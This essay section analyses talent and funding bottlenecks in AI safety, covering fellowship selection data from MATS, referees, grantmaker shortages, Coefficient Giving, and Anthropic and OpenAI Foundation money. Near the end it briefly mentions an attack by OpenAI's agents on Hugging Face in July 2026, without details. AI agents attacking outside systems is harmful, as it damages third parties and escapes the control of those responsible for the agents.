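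Medical education has a similar problem. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students on American programmes that combine a medical degree with a doctorate. None of the application data they examined predicted performance on the programme or later research effort, even when they compared the top and bottom fifths. That study, too, could follow only admitted students.

The MATS results fit the worked example well. Reviewers can remove many unsuitable people but can't reliably rank the rest, and a programme with thousands of applicants has to set its cutoff somewhere among them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that people who run fellowships are usually sceptical about letting AI systems review applications, except to reject obvious mismatches. MATS went further in 2026, and nobody will know whether it worked until the fellows' ratings come in.

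Weak assessment doesn't explain all the unfilled posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that at least a few policy fellowships had unfilled places, and suggests that too few of their applicants may have met the basic requirements. A fellow who disappoints leaves after a few months, so a fellowship has less reason than an employer to leave a place empty out of caution. If the finding holds up once the data are published, it will be some of the better evidence that suitable people are scarce for certain kinds of policy work.

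### How replaceable the best candidate is

When hundreds of people apply for a job, an able candidate may wonder whether to apply, since someone nearly as good would probably take it if she didn't. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) argues that the answer depends on how ability is distributed among the applicants.

Suppose ability follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Among 100 applicants, the best will score about 138 on average and the second best about 132, a gap of 4%. The gap shrinks with more applicants. Suppose instead that output is much more unequal, so that the number of people who can reach a given level falls to a quarter each time that level doubles. The best applicant will then typically produce about 41% more than the runner-up, whether there are 100 applicants or 1,000. The runner-up could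 nearly replace the best applicant in the first case, but in the second the employer would lose a lot by having to hire the runner-up instead.

Both calculations assume that the employer can tell who is best. In two of the MATS rounds, application scores explained roughly a quarter of the variation in later performance, which is a correlation of about 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap between the two top scorers in the bell-curve example falls from 4% to about 2%. So even where people differ a great deal, an employer's first choice may be only slightly better on average than its second, because the employer will often rank them in the wrong order.

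This makes the leaders' answers to Rethink Priorities harder to interpret. The large premium they put on their first choice for a senior post could reflect real differences between candidates or too much faith in the hiring process. A fair way to check would be to hire both the first choice and the runner-up when money and supervision allow, and compare their work a year later.

How much an applicant adds to the field also depends on what happens to the person she displaces. If the runner-up soon finds another useful post, the field gains almost a whole extra worker. If the runner-up goes back to medicine, the field gains only the difference in how well the two would have done the job.

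### The argument that the community lacked vetting capacity

Money might also go unspent while talented people lack jobs because new organisations that could employ them can't get funding. Alfrink (2019), in *EA is vetting-constrained*, estimated that effective altruism had at least 10 to 20 such organisations, and knew the founders of five. Alfrink suspected that grantmakers were rejecting them for falling below a high standard, but also that grantmakers lacked the time to find out how good they were, and thought that overstretched grantmakers funded established groups because these seemed safer.

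The evidence was anecdotal. One grantmaker told a start-up that it relied more heavily on references because it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project. Another start-up approached at least four grantmakers, three of which deferred to a fourth. That grantmaker promised a decision in November, then December, then after the holidays, and said it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly.

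Several people with grantmaking experience replied, and only some of them agreed. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported building the movement, had received fewer applications than expected and had time to assess more. The fund had approved about a quarter of them and found about half clearly below its standard. Investigating the borderline quarter further only confirmed first impressions. The manager thought there were too few projects and too little mentoring for people who might start one. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round.

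A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy took a middle position, saying that the easy grants were gone and the remaining ones took more effort because the founders were inexperienced, the case was confusing or the plan needed changing. Another reader thought the scarcest input was the time of senior experts, whom grantmakers have to consult about ambitious proposals. If so, hiring more grantmakers would help less than Alfrink hoped. A third reader pointed out that venture capitalists often back companies without being leading experts, mostly by judging the founders.

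The replies support a narrower claim than the one in Alfrink's title. In 2019, ambitious research projects were probably waiting for assessors, but small movement-building projects were not. Founders and job applicants needed attention from the same few people, who could judge unfamiliar work and help improve it.

### Why a known referee counts for so much

When an employer can learn little from an application, they will value the opinion of someone who has watched the candidate work. Suppose half of the people a trusted researcher recommends are suitable, compared with one in twenty of all applicants. The screen in the worked example passes suitable people 15 times as often as unsuitable ones. A recommended candidate who passes has a 94% chance of being suitable (odds of 15 to 1), while a stranger who passes has a 44% chance (15 to 19). An employer with room for one person will choose the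 recommended candidate, even though both did equally well on the screen.

In summer 2026, only 250 of the 2,203 applicants to MATS had a referee at an AI safety organisation. Mentors ranked 19.6% of these applicants and 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* These figures exaggerate the difference, because people who dropped out early often hadn't named any referees. Mentors ranked 11.5% of all applicants with two referees on record.

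If mentors had unfairly favoured well-connected people, connected fellows should have done worse than the rest, because they would have met a lower standard. In the one earlier round with suitable data, they did slightly better. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* gives an average rating of 7.65 for the 32 fellows with an AI safety referee and 7.31 for the other 54. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for those without one, which fits employers' complaint that professors praise everybody. The sample is small, and mentors may rate people from familiar circles more generously. Once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores, knowing whether a fellow had an AI safety referee did not improve the prediction of mentors' ratings.

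So a reference from a well-known researcher probably does provide some information about an applicant, but relying on one disadvantages suitable people who have no way to get it. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) notes that MATS asks applicants for two references. A newcomer may need a well-known researcher's reference to win a fellowship but have no way to meet such a researcher without the fellowship.

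Mid-career applicants have a related problem, because the people who know their work best are usually in another industry. At MATS, mentors ranked only 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for research, but to hire a former civil servant with twenty years of good references, an AI safety employer also has to trust referees it doesn't know.

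Distance makes it even harder to become known. The applicant who shared time records from 2018 had flown from Germany to a conference in San Francisco to get career advice and learn about jobs. The trip cost between 10% and 50% of the money the applicant had to live on. About 40% of applicants in Open Philanthropy's 2018 round said they would need a visa to work in the United States, as did 30% of the 58 who did best on the work tests. At the time, Open Philanthropy found these visas fairly difficult to get. Demand is also strong outside the United States. A three-month fellowship in Cape Town took ten people, or about 1 in 100 applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

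Personal networks also shaped who applied to Open Philanthropy. Of the 58 best performers, 90% had heard about the job from several sources in its existing networks, and none came through its outreach to strangers. Muehlhauser didn't give the same figure for all applicants, so the 90% doesn't show that insiders performed better. He also suspected that one of the work tests had rewarded people who already knew certain ideas.

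Employers can reasonably reply that a bad hire does more harm in a team of ten than in a company of thousands, especially if the new person will be choosing research projects or handling sensitive information. They can also point to their efforts to be fair. Open Philanthropy, for example, graded its tests without knowing whose they were, paid people for their time and approached candidates from under-represented groups. This is a good defence of caution with any one candidate but a weaker defence of the whole system, because each employer considers the harm from its own bad hires but not the loss to the field when a good applicant gives up.

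Screening errors do the most damage when every employer relies on the same referees. If the screen in the worked example made its mistakes at random, a suitable person who applied to five similar organisations would have a 99% chance of passing at least one. But if all five look for the same endorsement and she lacks it, they may all reject her.

### What could reduce the mistakes

Standard evaluations would make better use of what mentors already learn about fellows. A mentor who has supervised someone for three months could answer a fixed set of questions, and the fellow could send the answers to employers who don't know the mentor, which would help newcomers most. MATS already collects ratings on four qualities, including domain skill and research execution, but mentors tend to give similar scores for all four, and a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation. Scores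 might also rise once mentors knew that a fellow's job depended on them. Specific questions would work better, such as whether the fellow noticed her own mistakes and whether the mentor would hire her.

Short work trials suit jobs with a clear product. A week is probably enough to see whether someone can fix a broken evaluation or organise an event. Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that open-ended research takes longer to judge, since Muehlhauser doubted he could assess most late-stage candidates well in less than four to six weeks. Trials of that length exclude many people with jobs, children or visa problems. The 12 trialists also found the programme more stressful than expected, and Open Philanthropy planned to try out far fewer people at a time in future.

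Employers can save applicants a lot of time by leaving long tasks until late in the process, as *On failing to get EA jobs* recommends. If all 1,000 applicants in the worked example did ten hours of tasks, they would spend 10,000 hours. A one-hour form for everyone, followed by nine hours of tasks for the 68 who passed, would take about 1,600. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on material for particular mentors, and didn't get an offer. In the summer 2026 round, MATS left the choice of particular mentors until its third stage.

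Sharing near-miss candidates looks more promising. In the example, an employer with four posts would have about 25 people left over after the work test, nearly three-quarters of them suitable. Another organisation that needed similar skills would do much better starting with those 25 than with a new pool in which only 5% were suitable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests sending such candidates straight to interviews at other programmes or keeping a shared database, and notes that application forms often let candidates agree to share their details with other employers. MATS's 63 waitlisted applicants would be an obvious group to start with.

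There is little evidence yet on how well sharing a list of rejected applicants with other employers works. Open Philanthropy offered to introduce some of its strongest rejected applicants to other employers, but Muehlhauser wrote too early to say how many found jobs that way. A shared list also doesn't help the 20 suitable people whom the first screen rejected, and it could hurt their chances if other employers recruited only from the list. Programmes could reduce that risk by giving a few places to people just below the cut-off and checking how they did. MATS did something similar by accident when 14 trainees of one mentor, Neel Nanda, failed the central screen but stayed in the process. Mentors ranked 57% of them, though mostly through Nanda's own separate selection.

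Programmes could write better rejection letters with little extra work. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) argues that these letters should redirect applicants and help them improve, and its follow-up, *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* (2026), recommends at least two versions. One could tell a strong candidate that she met the standard but the programme was full, and the other could point a beginner to a course. Assessors would not need to write individual feedback, but the programme would have to record why it rejected each person.

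Organisations could also publish how many people applied for each post and how many they hired. The pseudonymous applicant of 2019 would have chosen applications more carefully and looked for other careers sooner with a better idea of the competition. But a single ratio can put off strong candidates, because it counts everyone who filled in the form. MATS made offers to about 1 in 17 of those who applied in summer 2026, compared with two in three of those a mentor ranked. With figures for each stage, strong candidates could judge their chances much better, and funders could see how many good people an organisation had to turn away for lack of room.

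## Funding since 2015 and the shortage of people to award it

Funders have much the same problem as employers, because they must find a few good proposals among many plausible ones. In 2015, Todd argued that AI safety needed talent more than donations. Since then, funders have moved in and out of being short of money several times.

Open Philanthropy had just begun to fund the field in 2015. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants soon became much larger. In 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University.

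By 2021 Todd thought that funding across effective altruism had grown faster than the number of people. In *Is effective altruism growing?* he estimated that donors had committed around $46 billion, a sum that had grown by about 37% a year since 2015. The number of people involved had grown by only 10 to 20% a year, so the money per person had at least doubled. Donors were giving away about 1% of the total each year. However, most of the $46 billion was held in shares and cryptocurrency by a few very rich people who had said they intended to give it away, and much of it was meant for global health.

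One of those people was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects meant to improve the long-term future. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Because its staff was small, it gave budgets to more than 100 outsiders, who could recommend grants on their own judgement. Their recommendations led to 168 of the 262 but totalled about $31 million, an average of $185,000 per grant. The staff initiated only 25 themselves, worth about $73 million.

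FTX collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some recipients had already hired people, expecting money that never came, while others worried that the bankruptcy estate would reclaim what they had spent. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

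The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money by the summer of 2023 and appealed to the public for donations. Open Philanthropy offered to add two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. But the fund also had too few people to assess applications, which *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* links to the rapid turnover of its managers. More money would have let the fund approve more of the applications it had already assessed, but it needed more assessors to answer the applicants who were still waiting.

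In February 2025, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. Applicants only had to send a 300-word outline at first. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, expects its AI grants to rise by about 150%, from about $400 million in 2025 to around $1 billion in 2026. The field's workforce had been growing by only about 40% a year.

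### Money from the AI companies

Anthropic's staff and founders could soon give much more than that. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports TechCrunch's estimate that the company's charitable commitments were worth $156 billion at $95 a share. Two trading days after the debut, the shares had fallen to $87.64, reducing the value of the commitments to about $144 billion.

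| Source of money | Rough value | Why it may not arrive soon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has announced no timetable for grants |
| Shares pledged by Anthropic staff | $21 billion | Staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $49 billion | The match depends on the staff pledges |
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | The founders can revoke them, and their sale restrictions last up to a year |
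| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | OpenAI has not yet listed its shares |

The founders' figure uses the initial price of $83 a share, and the other Anthropic figures use $87.64. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings is from the end of 2025.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches the shares that longer-serving employees pledge three to one, and those that newer employees pledge one to one. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, so some donations could come before the spring. Others may take much longer, because many employees use donor-advised funds, which let donors give shares now and choose the charities later, with no minimum annual payout.

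Anthropic's early commitments include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these sums is budgeted for long-term risk research. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose writing has influenced many technology donors, hopes the new money will help end extreme poverty, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and animal charities are hopeful too.

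The share that goes to AI safety will therefore matter more than the total. Suppose that over ten years, staff give away the $70 billion from their pledges and the company's match. If 2% of it went to AI safety, the field would gain $140 million a year, about a third of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. If 20% did, the field would gain $1.4 billion a year and need about 47 more grantmakers, assuming each awards $30 million a year.

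Giving can lag far behind wealth, as it did at the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, but it made only about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its giving has since sped up, with $1 billion in commitments approved and several hundred million dollars paid out over eight months in 2026, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* from the Chinese news site TMTPost.

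One of the OpenAI Foundation's three programmes, AI Resilience, supports technical ways to reduce the risks of AI. The other two cover the life sciences and civil society. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026. In October the foundation announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes this funding as helping people use local services, the arts and journalism. The foundation could become a major funder of long-term risk research, but its total spending gives little idea of how much it spends on that research now.

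### How a grant is made

Some grants start with an application. A grantmaker reads the proposal, asks about the plan, the budget and the people, and often suggests changes. She also considers whether the project could do harm and whether it would go ahead without the grant. Once she and her colleagues approve it, legal and finance staff arrange the payment. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* noted that legal and operating costs depend much more on the number of grants than on their size. Grants to individuals or to people abroad often take extra work.

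Renewals can be much faster because the grantmaker already knows the organisation. But a Coefficient Giving grantmaker who joined the discussion said that renewals often involve more than deciding whether to keep funding a group. Grantmakers also encourage successful groups to expand, help them make important hires and advise them on strategy.

Finding a founder for a project that doesn't exist yet takes the most time. The grantmaker identifies something the field lacks, outlines an organisation that could supply it, recruits someone to lead it and helps them get started. People in the field call this active grantmaking. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the May 2026 appeal for grantmakers, says the field needs dozens of such projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and technology for checking compliance with agreements on AI.

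Muehlhauser's team has shifted towards founder searches because it wasn't getting good applications for many of these gaps. Founder searches take far more staff time per dollar than renewals or applications, so the team made room for them by closing an open call for proposals that it wanted to keep. That decision is better evidence of a staff shortage than a general complaint about workload.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published how its grantmakers divide their time. The hypothetical year below shows how a grantmaker could award about $30 million while spending most of her time on a small part of that money.

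| Work | Number | Hours each | Total hours | Money awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals of $2 million | 10 | 20 | 200 | $20 million |
| New applications for $500,000 | 10 | 40 | 400 | $5 million |
| Founder searches leading to a $3 million grant | 2 | 400 | 800 | $6 million |
| Meetings, training and strategy | | | 200 | none |
| Total | | | 1,600 | $31 million |

In this example, renewals make up nearly two-thirds of the money but take only an eighth of her time. If she had not been hired, her colleagues would probably have made the renewals anyway, but they would have given up 200 hours of founder searches and the $1.5 million in grants those searches would have led to. The field would also have gone without her $5 million in new grants and her two new organisations. Hiring her therefore added $12.5 million in grants that year, although she awarded $31 million.

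### The dispute of May 2026

Muehlhauser thought that the figure of $30 million for a new grantmaker's first year could plausibly be more than $100 million. The hire adds only the part of this sum that colleagues would not have funded anyway, and he does not estimate how much that is.

A funder that lacks the grantmakers to award money this year can still award it later. If a new grantmaker lets the funder award $12.5 million this year instead of next, and each dollar does 10% more good a year earlier, she adds as much value as a $1.25 million donation. That is still several times a plausible salary, so the hire would be well worth making, but it is much less than $30 million. The figure would be higher if the funder were still short of staff next year and the money had to wait longer. Muehlhauser would also put the loss from a year's delay well above 10%, because he thinks very powerful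 AI may be close.

Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, was the reader who had stopped passing such appeals on to his friends. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sometimes hires him as a temporary grantmaker. Its temporary grantmakers have often been in the community for a while but don't always have long experience in AI safety. They investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars, mostly to organisations that seem good and short of money.

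Alexander argued that if this method is easy to do well, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it is hard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing more harm than good and should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be doing good work while Coefficient Giving pleaded for grantmakers and these organisations still lacked money.

More grantmakers would close only some of the funding gaps that Muehlhauser described in reply. They would help an organisation that is waiting for a review or has found new uses for money since its last grant, because staff can't investigate every such claim every few months. But an organisation that wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving needs another donor, and one that falls below Coefficient Giving's minimum return would need that minimum lowered. Muehlhauser didn't say how much money each case involved, so his reply explains how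 Alexander's five organisations could be short of money but doesn't show that a lack of grantmakers was the usual cause. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not at the level Alexander had in mind.

Alexander's examples don't disprove the shortage. The five grants would total $50 million, or 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to award for AI in 2026. To spend the rest in the same way, it would need to find many more organisations that could use $10 million each, but McAleese's lists contain only about 116 active organisations, most of them small.

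Muehlhauser also responded to the comparison with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. As far as he knew, nearly all of its grants respond to applications, whereas the people he was hiring would probably spend most of their time on strategy and searching for founders. This difference may explain why temporary assessors work for one funder and not the other. But if temporary assessors can handle ordinary applications well, Coefficient Giving could give them that work so that its permanent staff can look for founders. Another reader noted that funders in other fields routinely bring in outside experts part-time to assess grants, though in AI safety it might be hard to find experts who don't depend on the same funders.

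Muehlhauser sometimes knows things about an applicant that make him doubt the Survival and Flourishing Fund's decision. A reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund why it had turned each applicant down or left it waiting. This would take little effort and would help the fund a great deal. The fund could then distinguish applicants still waiting in a queue, which are good opportunities for another donor, from those turned down for a poor track record, which call for caution.

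### How many grantmakers are enough

Marcus Abramovitch extended McAleese's estimates to about 1,400 FTE in AI safety in 2026 and assumed about 50 full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 FTE per grantmaker. If an average organisation has about ten staff, that is fewer than three organisations each. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle far more, especially since many grants are renewals and the staff of AI companies and governments don't need grants.

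*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of AI safety grantmakers at 30 to 60, based on an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker. With 1,400 FTE in total, there are 23 to 47 FTE per grantmaker. Even the upper figure equals only about five ten-person organisations. A reader who knew of space technology grants, whose applications can run to 75 pages, thought Abramovitch's ratio looked low compared with other fields.

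The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably an underestimate, and that the ratio should instead compare grantmakers with everyone who could work in the field if they had funding, because grantmakers spend much of their time bringing people into it. Abramovitch found this unconvincing, because that group could include almost anyone. He added that when a field has more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

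Given Abramovitch's count, reviewing existing organisations probably doesn't take up all of 50 people's time. The count is much weaker evidence about founder searches, which could occupy any number of grantmakers. If an average grantmaker spends 400 hours on each new organisation, as in the example above, 200 searches a year would fill the working hours of 50 people. Whether that would be a good use of their time depends on how good the resulting organisations are.

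Aaron Scher thought this was the main thing to find out. He judged that AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants, and wrote that hiring more grantmakers therefore makes sense only if active grantmaking works. He had not seen evidence that it did and expected it to be very hard, so he wondered whether ordinary field-building would be a better use of the money. Muehlhauser's appeal reports "strong success" with founder searches but gives no figures.

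Coefficient Giving could provide most of the missing evidence from its own records. For each founder search, it could publish how many hours staff spent, whether anyone took the job, and whether the organisation still seemed worth funding three years later. Successful examples alone would prove little, because every funder has some. Coefficient Giving could also compare the organisations that came from founder searches with those that applied in the usual way.

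### Whether to investigate less

A reader named Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly instead of hiring more investigators. Buhl had the impression that its grantmakers spend a lot of time forming their own detailed views of each grant. Hazell replied that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating less thoroughly than a year before, but stressed that this was only his impression.

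Cutting the time per grant would help if there were a queue of good proposals. Suppose a grantmaker has 400 hours and each grant is for $500,000. She can make 10 grants if she spends 40 hours on each proposal, or 40 grants if she spends 10. If the careful grants do 30% more good per dollar on average, 10 of them do as much good as 13 quick ones. The 40 quick grants would therefore do about three times as much good in total for four times the money, which would be a good trade for a funder with money it can't spend.

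It would stop being a good trade if she ran out of proposals after the tenth, because she could not use the 300 hours saved to make more grants. Quick decisions are also dangerous when a grant can do serious harm. One reader said Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight", and saw it as a reason for care. But that grant was large and prominent, so it is a poor guide to how carefully a funder should check a $50,000 workshop request.

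A funder can spend less time checking a proposal without accepting a lower expected return, especially if it already knows the organisation. Muehlhauser defended a minimum return, which is reasonable for money that could do more good elsewhere or later, but he didn't answer Buhl's point about the depth of investigation. A funder could test the effect of shorter reviews by giving half of its routine renewals a short review and the rest the usual one, then comparing the decisions and results.

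### Why more grantmakers are hard to hire

Readers also asked why Coefficient Giving ends hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned. Muehlhauser explained that it sometimes offers a job to the runner-up but won't hire anyone below its standard, partly because managers' time is scarce as well. One reader replied that this hardly seemed enough to justify leaving millions unspent. Another said Coefficient Giving should then hire more managers, though managers are scarce across the field.

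Coefficient Giving received over 1,500 applications for its grantmaker and senior generalist roles, according to a rejection email that an applicant posted after the round. In May, it had extended its deadline because it had too few. Many people may have applied after the extension, and "too few" may have meant too few promising applications, which could explain the high total despite the earlier shortage. According to the email, successful candidates had meaningful experience of AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, proposed important and neglected projects, and reasoned well about uncertainty.

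Grantmakers do not always need experience. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies, all of whom directed large sums within 18 months. A reader later added that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Hazell said that senior people were much scarcer, but that being bright and wanting to help wasn't enough at any level.

Critics worry that young grantmakers award money for policy work without ever having done any. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports one such grantmaker's view that moving a senior person into grantmaking usually means the field loses too much of their other work. The grantmaker also argued that advocacy experience teaches less than people expect, because advocates rarely find out which of their actions worked. The grantmaker had a personal interest in this defence, having also started young. Even if advocates rarely learn what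 worked, they may be better at spotting plans based on a misunderstanding of how a legislature works.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same period. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that growing faster might reduce quality. But at these rates, a shortage of a few dozen people may not last long, provided the new grantmakers stay long enough to train others.

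Peter Slattery, another reader, suggested letting more people award very small grants and then giving bigger budgets to those who chose well. Funders could judge candidates by their decisions, and some small projects would get funded along the way. But the results of a $5,000 grant are mostly luck, so a candidate would need to award many grants, and explain her reasons in advance, before anyone could tell whether she had good judgement.

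### A shortage of founders

Muehlhauser acknowledged that a shortage of founders to carry out grantmakers' ideas was another bottleneck, but thought grantmakers could find more of them by spending more time searching. Much of his team's success came from finding people outside its immediate networks, who then used its grants to build large new organisations.

Buhl, who had done some work on starting new organisations, was more doubtful. Buhl thought it was usually better to found one organisation yourself than to get others to found a couple, because it is hard to convey a vision and to find talented people who aren't already doing something just as useful. If that is right, some people who would make good grantmakers should be founders instead, and hiring them to look for founders would leave fewer potential founders to find.

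The rewards don't encourage people to found AI safety organisations. Founders take on more risk and responsibility than researchers but often get no more recognition, whereas the chief executive of a company usually has the highest pay and status. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that founders need credibility to win funding or a place in an incubator, a programme that helps people start organisations. They usually earn it through research, so people who would be good at running an organisation but have no research record may never get the chance.

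But the same overview found no solid evidence that founders are too scarce. Its guess is that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, and no incubator has said publicly that it lacks promising applicants. Many would-be founders may have ideas and ability but no one to help them turn these into an organisation. Grantmakers could partly check this by recording how often founder searches fail because they turn up nobody suitable, and how often because the suitable person says no.

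New organisations could not absorb most of the money quickly. If 30 started in a year and each spent $3 million, they would use $90 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to award for AI in 2026. Most of the money therefore has to go to existing organisations, which have to grow or stay with one funder for longer than they would like.

### Depending on one large funder

Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Constraints on its position lead Coefficient Giving to avoid whole categories of projects, and good projects in those categories can struggle to find money anywhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $38 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent. A policy group that needed $5 million a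 year and that Coefficient Giving couldn't fund would have to win about an eighth of the two funds' combined giving.

So the field can be short of money for some projects while its largest funder has more than it can award. Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would not help the projects it won't fund, but a much smaller amount of money from a donor with different limits could help them a lot.

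A dominant funder's mistakes also matter more. If ten funders each wrongly rejected a good project half the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance of all ten rejecting it would be about one in a thousand, compared with one in two for a single funder. Small funders reduce this risk much less if they copy the large funder's decisions.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot, but that he didn't expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". KSL also quotes the head of an animal welfare charity, who says that effective altruists learned from the collapse of FTX not to rely too heavily on one funder.

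Money from AI companies would increase the number of donors, but it might not make the field's income much safer. If AI shares fell sharply, Anthropic's staff, its founders and the OpenAI Foundation would all have less to give at once. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the field's funding to AI companies using the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and the next wave of such funding depends on the AI companies listing their shares.

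Independence is another concern. A group that tests Anthropic's models might hesitate to publish unfavorable results if most of its donors held Anthropic shares. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares before they give and by promising several years of unconditional funding, but some risk would remain because the group would still know where its next grant was likely to come from.

### Why small projects can be short of money

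An individual who needs $50,000 may find it harder to get funding than an established organisation that needs $2 million, partly because of the time a grantmaker has to spend on each grant. Suppose a grant of *s* dollars takes *h* hours of staff time, the funder values each hour at *t* dollars, and each dollar granted does *g* times as much good as it would in the funder's next-best use. The grant is worth making if *gs* is greater than *s* + *th*, or equivalently if *g* is greater than 1 + *th*/*s*.

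If an hour of a grantmaker's time is worth $2,000, a $2 million renewal that takes 20 hours needs to do only 2% more good per dollar than the alternative. A $50,000 grant that takes ten hours needs to do 40% more. The funder could therefore turn down the small project even if it was the better use of each dollar. As grantmakers become scarcer, their time becomes more valuable, which raises the required advantage most for small projects.

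Short grants to individuals are especially demanding for grantmakers. A one-year grant for one person needs a new decision every year, while a renewal for an organisation of 30 covers 30 people at once. This is another reason Abramovitch's average of 28 FTE per grantmaker could understate how much work grantmakers do. It also explains why Coefficient Giving's spending can rise quickly without helping independent researchers much.

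A large funder can avoid some of this work by giving a block of money to others to distribute as small grants. The FTX Future Fund did this with its outside recommenders, and the Long-Term Future Fund and BlueDot specialise in small grants. The large funder then only has to assess the people choosing the grants, but it gives up some control and may not hear about a bad grant until after the money has been paid out.

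### Competition from company salaries

Funders can pay for more posts, but they compete with AI companies for the people to fill them. Pledges by Anthropic's staff give an idea of how much employees can earn at these companies. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and about half take part in its donation programme, so TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion in pledged shares comes to nearly $9 million per participant. The typical pledge is probably much smaller, because early employees hold far more shares than recent ones, but these figures exclude the shares that employees plan to keep.

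A nonprofit can't match that, but a funder could narrow the gap. An extra $200,000 a year for each of the 604 people on McAleese's technical list would cost about $121 million, or an eighth of Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026. The money might keep some researchers from leaving for companies, but it would do little to keep those who could earn millions, and much of it would go to people who would have stayed anyway.

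Besides pay, leading companies offer researchers access to their newest models and more computing power, and some researchers think they can do more for safety there. An employee can also donate her shares. If she pledges $1 million worth and the company adds three shares for each of hers, charities receive $4 million, enough to employ a researcher at $200,000 a year for 20 years. She might reasonably conclude that she does more good by staying, but this depends on the charities finding someone to hire with the money. If they can't find people with her skills, she might help them more by leaving to work for them than by donating.

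The share listing may also make it easier for Anthropic employees to leave. From spring 2027, many will be able to sell most of their shares, and some will no longer need a high salary. They could start organisations, supervise junior researchers at nonprofits or become the senior grantmakers whom Coefficient Giving has struggled to hire. Some will prefer to keep their jobs, and others may leave the field. If few of the newly rich employees move to nonprofits, funders will have learned that low pay was not the main obstacle.

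## The same question in biosecurity, nuclear risk and general catastrophe research

AI safety's shortage of experienced people might result from its wealth, since a field whose donors can't give away all their money will complain more about a lack of people. Research on nuclear war, pandemics and global catastrophe in general shares some of AI safety's donors, but its funding has changed differently over time. If these fields lack the same kinds of people despite having less money, the shortage probably comes from the work itself.

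### Different causes, different gaps

In *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap*, Spartz (2018) argued that effective altruists disagreed about shortages because each was generalising from a different cause area. She estimated the gaps in each area separately.

| Cause | People needed | Money needed |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | About 10 | About $86 million |
| Animal welfare | Over 100 | Small for donors who agree with the main funder's priorities, large for others |
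| AI safety | About 50 | Small |
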